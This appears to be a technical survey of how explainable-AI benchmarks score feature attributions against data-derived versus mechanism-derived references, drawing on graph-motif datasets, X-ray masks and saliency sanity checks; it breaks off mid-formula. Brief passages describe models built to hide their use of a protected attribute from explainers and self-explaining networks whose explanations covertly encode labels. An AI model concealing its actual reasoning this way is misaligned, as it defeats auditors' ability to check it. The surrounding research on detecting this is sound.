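# Scoring explanations of AI models against the data or against the model's mechanism

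## What an explanation score compares

Interpretability research, also called explainable AI or XAI, studies how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. A model learns its own rule from examples, and the people who trained it usually cannot read that rule from the trained model. Researchers have proposed several hundred methods for recovering part of the rule. These methods often give contradictory explanations, so researchers have built benchmarks to rank them. A benchmark scores each explanation by comparing it with a reference, and the meaning of a high score depends on which reference is used.

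### Models and explainers

A model is a function f that maps an input to an output, such as a photograph to the probability that it shows a zebra. The input consists of features, such as pixels, words, or the columns of a table. Many of the models researchers try to explain are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. An explainer takes either a model and an input or one part of a model, and returns an explanation. The explanation is about the model's mechanism, meaning the input features and internal steps that this model uses to produce its output.

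The most common form of explanation is a feature attribution. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines it as a list of numbers (e₁, …, e_D), one per input feature, where e_j estimates how important feature x_j was for the model's prediction on one input.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented these gradients for image classifiers as saliency maps. Gradients are misleading where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though setting x to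 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. The paper's method, integrated gradients, accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the actual one. In the example, it attributes the full change of 1 to x.

Shapley values come from game theory. The calculation switches the features one at a time from a neutral value to their actual value, credits each feature with the change in output when it is switched, and averages these credits over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee built the explainer SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

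These methods can disagree even about a simple function. Suppose f = min(x₁, x₂), with both features starting at 0 and ending at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients credit the whole change to x₁, while Shapley values credit each feature with one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these results. On real models the disagreements are larger and harder to settle. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applies several explainers to a neural network's classification of one patient as diabetic. The plain gradient ranked the diabetes pedigree function first. SHAP ranked blood glucose first and counted body mass index against the diagnosis, while integrated gradients counted body mass index in favour of it. At most one of these explanations can describe the network well, and the outputs alone don't show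 which, if any, does.

### Where the reference answer comes from

Many benchmarks score an explainer by how closely its output agrees with a reference answer, an explanation assumed to be correct. Researchers get reference answers from the data or human annotators, from experiments on the model's behaviour, or from verified knowledge of the model's internals.

A data-based reference comes from the dataset, its labels or human annotation, without any inspection of the model. For photographs, it is typically the box that an annotator drew around the object. For film reviews, *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) reports that many papers compare attributions with the sentiment tags that a standard dataset attaches to single words. For synthetic data, it is the rule that generated the labels. An online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial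 Intelligence, lists more than a hundred papers that score explanations in one of these ways. According to the catalogue, they share the premise that "accurate model predictions imply alignment with the intended rationale", meaning that if a model gets the right answer, it does so for the reasons the benchmark designer intended.

The premise can fail for synthetic data as well as for human labels, because knowing the rule that generated the labels is different from knowing the rule the model learned. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish ground truth about the process that produced the data from ground truth about which features influence the model's prediction. They want explainers to describe those features even when the model relies on a spurious correlation.

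To get at it they intervene. If S_j is a part of the input, its reference importance is

g_j = f(x) − f(x without S_j),

the change in the model's output when the part disappears. The approach comes from FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds by Hesse and colleagues, in which a researcher can redraw a bird without its beak or wings and run the model again. Natural photographs make this harder. Something has to fill the hole where the beak was, and the model may react to the filling. The choice of intervention matters too. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever it finds a beak or a wing. Removing one part at a time from a bird that has both changes nothing, so both parts get an importance of 0, which is plainly not a good account of the model.

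Neither the data nor experiments on the input can settle claims about a model's internal steps, because two networks may return the same output for every input and still compute it differently. This difference hardly matters for feature attribution, and Sundararajan and colleagues even require that two such networks receive identical attributions. But an explanation of what one part of a network does needs a reference from inside the network to be compared with. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to get such a reference. Researchers can set the weights of a small network by hand, so that they know how it works before anyone tries to explain it. Or they can overwrite internal values during a run. For example, they might take values that the network computed for "the capital of Italy is", insert them while it processes "the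 capital of France is", and check whether the output changes from Paris to Rome.

A reference that rests on verified knowledge of what the model computes, from interventions or from its internals, is a mechanism-based reference.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The two kinds of reference correspond to two qualities of an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it leads the judge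 to trust the model without good reason.

From this they conclude that faithfulness should not be scored against human-provided gold labels, which record what a model should do. An explainer also has to work on wrong predictions, where the "right" reasons are almost certainly not the model's reasons. They extend the warning to experiments that measure whether explanations help people. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will learn to trust predictions with highlighted content words and will make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

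Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *QUACKIE*, accept this criticism and try to build a task where the part of the input marked as important in the data is also the part the model uses. The model reads a passage and decides whether it contains the answer to a given question. The reference is the sentence with the answer, which they argue a model must use to succeed. To test this, they measured the model's confidence after deleting only that sentence, and again after deleting everything except that sentence. Confidence fell far more when the answer sentence was deleted. For the two models they tested, this result is evidence that the model uses the reference, which a box around an object lacks.

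### An example with four features

A toy case shows how much the choice of reference can matter. Each input has four binary features. Features x₁ and x₂ equal the label in every row of the dataset, and x₃ and x₄ are coin flips. The model, f(x) = x₁, uses only x₁ and is correct on every row.

A benchmark designer who looks only at the data finds two informative features and sets the reference to {x₁, x₂}. The mechanism-based reference is {x₁}. We can score two explainers with F1, a common measure of overlap between sets. Precision P is the share of returned features that are in the reference, recall R is the share of reference features that are returned, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The first explainer always returns {x₁, x₂}, without using the model. The second correctly returns {x₁}. Against the data-based reference, the correct explainer has P = 1 and R = 1/2, so F1 ≈ 0.67.

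| Explanation | F1 against {x₁, x₂} (data) | F1 against {x₁} (mechanism) |
|---|---|---|
| {x₁, x₂}, whatever the model | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| {x₁}, correct for this model | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The ranking reverses. Scoring only the inputs that the model predicts correctly, a common precaution, does not help here because the model is never wrong. More data of the same sort would not help either, because the difference between using x₁ and using x₂ shows up only on inputs where the two disagree, and the dataset has none. Someone has to make such an input by flipping one of the two features, and the output changes only when that feature is x₁.

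### Two models and one reference

The point holds for any two models m and m′ that give the same output on every input in the dataset but use different feature sets, U and U′. An explainer that is right about both models returns U for m and U′ for m′. A data-based reference depends only on the data, which the models share, so it is the same for both. It can match at most one of U and U′, so this explainer loses marks on at least one model. In the four-feature case, with f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂ as the two models, it loses marks on both, while an explainer that always returns {x₁, x₂} gets full marks on both despite being wrong about both.

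*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) makes essentially this argument. A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well on the same data. One use of explanations is to choose among them, for example to avoid a model that relies on race. A reference answer that stays the same for the whole group rewards explainers for hiding the differences between the models. Taking the reference from the model does not fully fix this if the comparison is too coarse. For a linear model with two features, Rawal and colleagues show that six common agreement metrics give any explanation the same score whether the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.02 and 0.01, because the metrics keep only the order and signs of the weights.

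Their alternative, AXE, needs no reference answer. It takes the few features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the data points closest to the input on those features alone, and checks whether the model's outputs on these neighbours predict its output on the input. This score does depend on the model. Rawal and colleagues tested it on models designed to hide their use of a protected attribute by behaving differently on the artificial inputs that some explainers use to probe a model. In all ten tests AXE scored the protected attribute (0.96 to 1.00) above the decoy features (0.68 to 0.77). In those datasets, however, the decoys were worse predictors of the model's output. In the four-feature example, x₁ and x₂ predict the output equally well on every row, so AXE would distinguish both from the coin flips but would score {x₁} and {x₂} the same, whichever one the model uses. Rawal and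 colleagues would probably not count this as a defect, since they hold that an explanation should not depend on how a model behaves away from real data, but it is a defect for someone who wants to know what the model does when x₁ and x₂ stop varying together.

One of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind existing tests of faithfulness seems to contradict the two-model argument. Under this "Model Assumption", two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, so an explainer that treats m and m′ differently would be unfaithful. If "the same predictions" means predictions on all possible inputs, the assumption has some appeal for feature attribution, and f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂ are no counterexample because they disagree whenever x₁ ≠ x₂. If it means predictions on the inputs in a test set, the example refutes the assumption.

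*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) provides some evidence that trained models differ in this way. It reports on 100 copies of the language model BERT, all trained on one dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the ordinary development set, their accuracies all fell between 83.6% and 84.8%. The copies were also tested on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Near-equal accuracy is weaker than identical predictions, and the result does not show which features each copy used. But it strongly suggests that a shared dataset and a good score do not determine the rule a model learns.

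### Swapping the model, and leaving it out

One way to check a benchmark is to keep the data fixed and swap the model for another that is known to work differently. A good explainer should then change its explanation, and its faithfulness score should be higher than if it had repeated the first one.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made such a swap in language models that explain their answers in words. They edited a model to produce two versions, one with Berlin as the capital of France and the other with London. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both versions should answer "No", but for different reasons, so the explanation that is faithful to one version is unfaithful to the other. A metric passes if it scores the faithful explanation strictly higher than the unfaithful one, and guessing would pass half the time. Zaman and Srivastava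 tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. No metric had a pass rate significantly above 0.50 on every task with both models. The most reliable metric, which rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, scored above 0.50 in all eight measurements but never above 0.61, and the difference from 0.50 was statistically significant in only five.

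Two details weaken this result. Some metrics give only a yes or a no, so they often tie, and a tie counts as a failure. That probably explains scores as low as 0.00, and it means that 0.50 is not the chance level for these metrics. The test also depends on the edits working. The researchers checked whether the edited model assigned the higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation, and on their analogy task it did so less than half the time. The most erratic scores come from that task (one metric got 0.94 with one model and 0.32 with the other) and deserve little weight. The fact-checking edits worked almost perfectly, but several metrics still scored below 0.50 on that task.

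The other check uses a model-blind baseline, a rule that produces or scores explanations without access to the model, such as always answering {x₁, x₂}. An explainer could match the baseline's benchmark score without having learned anything about the model.

A real example is the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). An explainer produces a heat map for an object category in a photograph, and it scores a hit if the hottest point lies on an object of that category, as marked by annotators' boxes or outlines. The paper includes a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. The images come from two standard collections, and the difficult ones contain a small target and at least one object of another category. These are the hit rates, in per cent, for explanations of CNN-S, one of the three networks tested.

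| Method | VOC07, all images | VOC07, difficult images | COCO, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 68.1 | 41.3 | 32.5 |
| Gradient | 78.6 | 59.8 | 38.7 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop (the paper's method) | 78.7 | 61.7 | 43.0 |

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a rule that always picks the centre of the image, without using the network or the picture's content, scores 69.5% on VOC07. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, does slightly worse than this rule. The gradient scores 78.6%, only 9.1 points above it. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, the centre rule drops to 27.7% and every explainer beats it.

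Beating the centre baseline is still weak evidence of faithfulness. A separate object detector, with no access to the network, would presumably find the objects far more often than any method in the table. The game can also score a correct explanation as wrong. The paper shows a heat map for "sink" that highlights the tap, counts it as a typical failure, and attributes this to taps and sinks often occurring together. If the network does recognise sinks by their taps, the map correctly showed what the network uses.

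## Models that solve the task without using the expected pattern

In the four-feature example, two features each predicted the label perfectly, so the model needed only one. Many benchmarks for explainers may contain the same ambiguity without their designers having noticed. The designers put a known pattern into the data, such as a shape in an image, and make the label depend on it. They train a model until it classifies almost every input correctly, then use the pattern as the reference answer, on the assumption that high accuracy means the model uses the whole pattern. But part of the pattern may be enough to get the label right.

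### A network that ignored the central objects

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses squares and circles to illustrate the problem. A network could separate the two shapes perfectly by responding to the whole square, to its straight sides or only to its corners.

They also trained a network on just two images, one per class, to show that this can happen. The image for class 0 has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge. The image for class 1 has a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. Both objects in an image predict its label, so both would count as the reference answer under the usual design.

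After training, the network classified both images correctly. Zhang and colleagues then made two copies of each image, one with only the central object and one with only the object at the edge. Accuracy stayed at 100% on the copies with edge objects but fell to 50%, the chance level for two classes, on the copies with central objects. They conclude that the network relied only on the edge objects. If so, an explainer that correctly highlights only the edge object gets a lower score for missing the central one.

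This experiment used only two training images, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. The word "completely" may also be too strong. An accuracy of 50% on two images means that the network put both in the same class, but the central objects could still have shifted its output without changing the class. For their main tests, Zhang and colleagues avoided the question by setting a network's weights by hand.

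### Houses attached to random graphs

Graph neural networks take graphs as input, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. Benchmarks for these networks often contain planted patterns. In the BA2Motif dataset, the designers attach a small pattern, or motif, to a random graph to make each input. Graphs of class 1 get a "house" (a square with a triangle on top), and graphs of class 0 get a ring of five nodes. The network has to name the class, and the reference answer for the explanation is the set of nodes in the motif.

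A house has five nodes and six edges. Removing the edge shared by its square and triangle leaves a ring of five nodes, so the two motifs differ by one edge. In the ring graphs, the average number of neighbours per node (the average degree) is exactly 2, so there are as many edges as nodes. A connected graph with this property contains exactly one closed loop. Here that loop is the ring, so the graph contains no triangle or square. A network can therefore classify every graph correctly by checking only for a triangle, or only for a square, without responding to the house as a whole.

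Suppose the network checks for a triangle. An explainer that correctly returns the triangle's three nodes has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 3/5 against the house, so its F1 is 0.75. A rule that always returns the house, with no access to the network, scores 1. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) raises this objection to BA-Shapes, a related benchmark in which houses are attached to one large random graph and the network classifies single nodes. There too, a square or a triangle inside the house can be enough for the network to classify a node.

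The extra edge also makes a cruder rule possible, based only on average degree. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, measured an average degree of 2 in every ring graph and 2.08 in every house graph. The difference comes from one more edge in a graph of 25 nodes, which gives two nodes an extra neighbour each and raises the average by 2/25 = 0.08. A threshold between the two values classifies BA2Motif perfectly without using shape. A threshold on average degree also works for two of the other three datasets they examined. In BA2grid, where class 1 has a 3 × 3 grid attached and class 0 has nothing, the average degree is at most 1.93 in one class and at least 2.20 in the other. In GridHouse, where class 1 has both a grid and a house and class 0 has only one, the margin is narrow (2.30 against 2.34). Only HouseColors, where the label depends on the colour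 of the house, has the same range of average degrees in both classes.

To test whether trained networks used this rule, Fontanesi and colleagues trained three kinds of graph network on each dataset. The best network of each kind classified every training, validation and test graph correctly. Two kinds, GIN and GC, are convolutional and have a separate layer for each round of passing information between neighbouring nodes. The third, GESN, is recursive and repeatedly applies one layer, whose weights stay untrained. The researchers scored explanations of these networks against the original motif reference and against a new reference for the degree rule, which marks the nodes with more than three neighbours. No node of a house has that many neighbours inside the house, so on BA2Motif the new reference mostly marks well-connected nodes in the random part of the graph.

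The score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen node in the reference gets a higher importance than a randomly chosen node outside it, so random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows BA2Motif results for integrated gradients and for CAM, which measures each node's importance by its contribution to the weighted sum that forms the network's output.

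| Network | Explainer | AUROC, motif reference | AUROC, degree reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | Integrated gradients | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| GESN | CAM | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.412 |
| GIN | CAM | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | Integrated gradients | 0.893 | 0.958 |
| GC | CAM | 0.843 | 0.965 |

Fontanesi and colleagues interpret these numbers as evidence that GESN learned the degree rule, while GIN and GC learned to recognise motifs. The evidence for GESN is fairly good, because its scores rise to between 0.987 and 1 under the degree reference on all three datasets that allow the rule. The evidence for GC is weak, because both explainers match the degree reference better on BA2Motif. For GIN on BA2grid, switching to the degree reference raises the integrated gradients score from 0.863 to 1 but lowers the CAM score from 0.954 to 0.822, so the two explainers support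 different conclusions. Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that gradients are biased towards well-connected nodes when the input features are constant, as they are in these three datasets. If so, the perfect scores of integrated gradients on GESN are also poor evidence, and the conclusion about GESN depends on CAM.

It is also somewhat circular to use explainers to find out what a network does and then conclude that a benchmark for explainers has the wrong reference. A more direct test, which the paper doesn't include, would add an edge far from the ring and check whether the network changes its answer to "house". However, the existence of the second rule can be confirmed without an explainer, by counting edges, so perfect accuracy on these three datasets cannot show that a network recognises the motif.

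### Other ways for a graph reference to fail

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, list five pitfalls of this kind of benchmark. One is redundant evidence, as in the example of the triangle and the square. Another is the bias term, a constant in the network that can make one class the default. A network might detect houses and output "ring" whenever it detects none. The nodes of the ring are then the reference answer for half of the dataset, although the network does not use them. The other three pitfalls are networks too inaccurate to have learned the pattern, architectures poorly suited to the pattern, and reference answers so trivial that an explainer can find them without any knowledge of the network.

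In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) note that trivial baselines, such as picking a random node or edge, can recover the reference explanation in some existing datasets. For example, if an explainer has to choose among ten edges around a node and eight of them belong to the motif, a random choice is right 80% of the time. They therefore include random explanations in their own comparison. When they measured how well a network's output was preserved using only the features that an explanation ranked highest, the best explainer of node features was only 0.001 better than a random explanation.

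For datasets with several valid references, Agarwal and colleagues compare the explanation with each and keep the best match. The match is the Jaccard index,

TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the nodes that are in both the explanation and the reference, FP those only in the explanation, and FN those only in the reference. One of their examples is MUTAG, a collection of molecules that a network classifies as mutagenic or not. A carbon ring with an NH₂ group and a carbon ring with an NO₂ group both count as valid explanations there. This is fairer to an explainer than a single reference, but it still doesn't ask which group the network uses. If a molecule has both groups and the network responds only to NO₂, an explainer that highlights NH₂ gets full marks.

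Agarwal and colleagues also offer a generator of synthetic graphs that is supposed to avoid redundant, weakly learned and trivial references. A generator can rule out some redundant and trivial patterns, but whether a particular network learned the intended pattern depends on the network, so someone has to check after training.

### Planted motifs in 2026

Researchers still use these references. In *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) present AMIGA, a graph model that computes its output as a sum of contributions from single nodes. They test its explanations on two synthetic datasets with planted motifs, BA-Reg 1 and BA-Reg 2, where the model predicts a number for each graph. Its explanations get an AUROC of 0.99 on one dataset and 1.00 on the other.

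In the section with these results, the AMIGA paper calls the measure plausibility, which is the right name for agreement with the data. It argues for faithfulness separately, on the ground that the node contributions add up exactly to the model's output. Its introduction calls the same numbers "explanation accuracy", which could be mistaken for a claim about faithfulness. If AMIGA's explanations are exact by construction, the AUROC of 0.99 shows that the model's contributions fall where the designers put the pattern.

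The comparison with other models is harder to interpret because they predict much worse. These are the results on BA-Reg 1, with the mean absolute error of the predictions next to the explanation score.

| Model and explainer | Prediction error | Explanation AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AMIGA, built-in explanation | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| GIN with GNNExplainer | 108.4 | 0.94 |
| GIN with integrated gradients | 108.4 | 0.88 |
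| GNAN, built-in explanation | 372.1 | 0.71 |
| G-NAMRFF, built-in explanation | 441.2 | 0.50 |

The explanation score falls as the predictions get worse. A model with an error a hundred times larger than AMIGA's has hardly learned the task, so it may well not use the motif, and an explanation that misses the motif could be accurate. This is the weak-predictor pitfall from Faber and colleagues' list. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues argue separately that GNAN blurs its importance scores across neighbouring nodes, but a low AUROC could result from either that defect or poor learning. Only the two GIN rows use the same model, so the difference of 0.06 between them does come from the explainers.

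Built-in explanations can also be misleading. Self-explainable graph networks typically have an extractor, which selects part of the graph, and a classifier, which predicts from the selected part. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* shows that many of these networks can reach the lowest possible error with explanations that are unrelated to how they infer the label. In principle, an extractor with access to the whole graph could recognise the house motif and then pass on an arbitrary node as a code for "class 1". The paper also shows that most faithfulness metrics can miss such cases. Comparing this explanation with the motif would give it a low score, so here the data-based score would be more useful than the metrics designed to replace it.

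### Human annotations as the expected pattern

Benchmarks with human annotations have the same design, except that annotators supply the pattern. ERASER, a collection of language tasks released in 2019, compares explanations with rationales, the passages that annotators marked as justifying a label. In medical imaging, the annotation is often a mask that a radiologist draws around the diseased area. A model's accuracy is, if anything, weaker evidence that it uses the expected pattern here than with planted motifs, because the designer of a synthetic dataset knows what generated the label, whereas a rationale records what convinced an annotator.

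ERASER also tests the model itself, by measuring how its output changes when the rationale is removed and when only the rationale is kept. But Rychener and colleagues point out a further difficulty with benchmarks that supply the data and let each researcher choose the model. The reference explains only correct answers, so a classifier that makes fewer mistakes appears to have better explanations. Leaving out the wrong predictions doesn't fully solve this, because each classifier is then scored on a different set of inputs.

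Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, argue that scores against human masks mainly grade the model. They trained a network to detect 14 lung conditions in chest X-rays and explained it with Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. They then produced two modified versions by further training. The loss for the first version was

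classification loss + α · (1/n) Σ ‖g(f, x) − M(x)‖²,

where g(f, x) is the heat map for image x, M(x) is the radiologists' mask, n is the number of images and α sets the weight of the second term. This term pulls the heat map into the mask. For the other version they inverted the mask, which pushes the heat map out of it. The table gives the AUC of the diagnoses (the same measure as AUROC) and the hit rate, meaning how often the hottest point of the map lies inside the mask.

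| Network | Atelectasis, AUC | Atelectasis, hit rate | Enlarged cardiomediastinum, AUC | Enlarged cardiomediastinum, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Map pulled into the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Map pushed out of the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Every row uses the same explainer, images and masks, and the diagnoses are about equally good. But the hit rate for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened area around the heart) ranges from 0.00 to 0.93. A researcher who tested Grad-CAM on only one of these networks would call it excellent or useless, depending on the network.

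The experiment can't establish whether the network's reasons changed along with the heat map. The extra term acts on the map, so training may have taught the network to use a different region, or it may have changed the map while the network kept using the same region. In the second case, a hit rate of 0.93 would be a high score for a false explanation. In either case, the hit rate doesn't measure how good Grad-CAM is.

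The effect was also much smaller in the main experiments by Baniecki and colleagues, which covered three architectures and four explainers other than Grad-CAM. They compared the share of total attribution inside the mask between the version with the map pulled in and the version with the map pushed out. The two versions differed by less than 0.1 in 20 of the 23 reported cases, and by close to zero for layer-wise relevance propagation. The X-ray table above shows how far a score can move, but changes that large are probably not typical.

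Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, compared agreement with human rationales to a measurement inside the model. Experts had labelled news sentences as biased or unbiased and marked the words responsible, on average fewer than two per biased sentence. The researchers trained each of four language models twice on the labels, once in the ordinary way and once with an extra loss that rewards the model for attending to the marked words. The eight resulting models had F1 scores between 0.805 and 0.863.

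For each model, they computed the AUROC between three attention-based explanations and the experts' words. The best explanation for each model scored between 0.535 and 0.687, so agreement was modest. The extra loss did not reliably improve agreement. In both BERT models, unlike in the X-ray networks, even the kind of attention that the loss acts on agreed less with the experts with the extra loss than without it.

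The internal measurement concerns attention heads, the components that move information between words. Chen and colleagues replaced the marked words with a mask symbol, ran the model on the masked sentence, and restored the original values of the 30 most influential heads. Retention is the fraction of the model's normal separation between biased and unbiased sentences that this recovers. It is high if a small circuit of heads produces the separation. Across the eight models, they found no consistent relation between retention and agreement with the experts. The RoBERTa models tended to have higher agreement and lower retention, and several BERT models had the reverse.

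This supports reporting the two quantities separately, as Chen and colleagues do, but it doesn't show that explanations that agree with the experts are unfaithful. Eight models are too few to rule out a relation. Retention also measures how concentrated a computation is, and a model could rely on exactly the words the experts marked while spreading the computation over a hundred heads. The damaged sentences lack the words the experts marked, so the internal measurement partly depends on the human reference it is meant to be independent of.

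### Can a task force the model to use the rationale?

One way to address all these cases is to build a task that no model can solve without the reference part of the input. Rychener and colleagues tried to do this with QUACKIE, where that part is the sentence containing the answer to a question. The logic is sound, and the deletion test reported earlier supports it on average, but the individual results vary a lot around that average.

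One of the two models in QUACKIE is a classifier whose output is nearly always close to 0 or 1. On the main dataset, SQuAD 2.0, deleting the answer sentence lowered its output by 0.62 on average. Since each change is about 0 or 1, the prediction changed in roughly 62% of the passages. In the other 38%, the classifier still predicted that the passage contained the answer. On the four additional datasets, this share was between 32% and 46%. Keeping only the answer sentence lowered the output by just 0.03 on SQuAD 2.0, so the sentence was almost always enough for the prediction but often not needed. Perhaps the other sentences were close enough to the question's topic to produce the same prediction. For those passages, an explainer that highlights another sentence may be describing the classifier correctly, but QUACKIE counts it as wrong.

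The explainers' scores fit this reading. The plain gradient picked the answer sentence in 75% of the passages for this classifier and in 91% for the other model, which depended more on that sentence in the deletion test. Some of this 16-point gap may therefore come from the classifier's weaker dependence on the answer sentence, not from errors in the explanations.

The argument also holds only if the model succeeds at the task, which includes recognising passages without an answer. The classifier was right on 91% of the SQuAD 2.0 passages that have an answer but on only 82% overall, so it did worse on those that have none. Every passage in the four additional datasets contains the answer, so a model that always outputs "yes" would reach 100% on them. The classifier's accuracies of 88% to 97% on these datasets are therefore no evidence that it uses the rationale. QUACKIE is still better founded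 than a benchmark with masks or motifs, because Rychener and colleagues checked their reference on the models they used. A stricter version could apply the check to each passage and keep only those where deleting the sentence changes the prediction.

### Explanations that have to depend on the model

Rawal and colleagues turn the general problem into a requirement for any score, which they call model relativism. When the model changes, the score should not always be better if the explanation stays the same. Two models may work alike and deserve the same explanation, so the requirement excludes only scores that can never be better when the explanations differ. A motif, a mask or a rationale stays the same for every model, so a score based only on agreement with it fails the requirement. The 2026 work on Rashomon sets, described earlier, applies the requirement to groups of equally accurate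 models.

The AXE paper argues that making the reference depend on the model is not sufficient either. For a linear model, a common choice is to use its coefficients as the reference for every input. This violates a second requirement, local contextualisation, which says that different explanations should be able to score best for different inputs. Scores based on deleting features and measuring the effect on the output satisfy both requirements but fail a third, on-manifold evaluation, which says that the model's behaviour on unnatural inputs should not affect the score. AXE is intended to meet all three, but the four-feature example showed that meeting the third can make it impossible to determine from the score which features the model used. Similarly, a score that disregards images with a missing object would not show whether the *AttributionLab* network used the edge or the centre.

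## Saliency maps that barely change when the model is randomised

Some popular explainers may barely use the model they are supposed to explain. A simple way to find them is to replace the trained model with one that has learned nothing useful and check whether the explanation changes.

### Two randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea and applied them to saliency maps, which show each pixel's attribution as a heat map.

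The first test randomises the model's weights. The researchers compute a map for an image, replace the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers, and compute the map again. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain, comparing each new map with the original. A later section covers the same kind of randomisation in language models.

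In the second test, the researchers shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 8, and train a network until it predicts the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. It can only do this by memorising the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compare its saliency maps for test images with those of a network trained on the true labels.

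Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between two maps with Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts the pixels of each map by attribution and compares the two orders. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They computed it once with the signs of the attributions and once with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and a measure based on the direction of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps with random noise, and every measure was within 0.005 of zero.

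### Which explainers passed

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that produces much cleaner pictures, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps of Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM. Randomising the weights left their maps almost unchanged on every network and dataset. For example, given an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's ages from their bones, Guided Backprop produced virtually the same map for a trained network as for one with entirely random weights, so the map would not help anyone find a fault in the trained network.

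Grad-CAM's pass was not clear-cut. When the ImageNet photo classifier Inception v3 was randomised, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backprop's did, as measured by structural similarity (SSIM).

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained mathematically why Guided Backprop behaves this way. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient passes back from the output only through the units that were active. Guided Backprop also sets negative gradient values to zero at each of these units.

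In a network with one layer of random filters and a random output layer, the gradient at a patch of the image is a sum of the filters that responded to the patch, each multiplied by its output weight. About half of these weights are negative, so the sum is noise. Guided Backprop keeps only the filters with positive weights. Filters respond to patches they partly resemble, so this positively weighted sum resembles the patch too. Nie and colleagues proved that, with enough filters, the whole map approximates the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain. For colour filters of 3 × 3 pixels, on the order of a thousand are enough. The proof is for random weights, but they also found that Guided Backprop maps for a trained VGG-16 network hardly changed when they chose a different class to explain.

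### Products with the input

Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, had mixed results. In the maps for one photograph, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. The rank correlation between the original maps and those from the randomised network stayed high when they used absolute values, but with signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

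The reason is the multiplication. For gradient-times-input, the attribution of pixel i is

e_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

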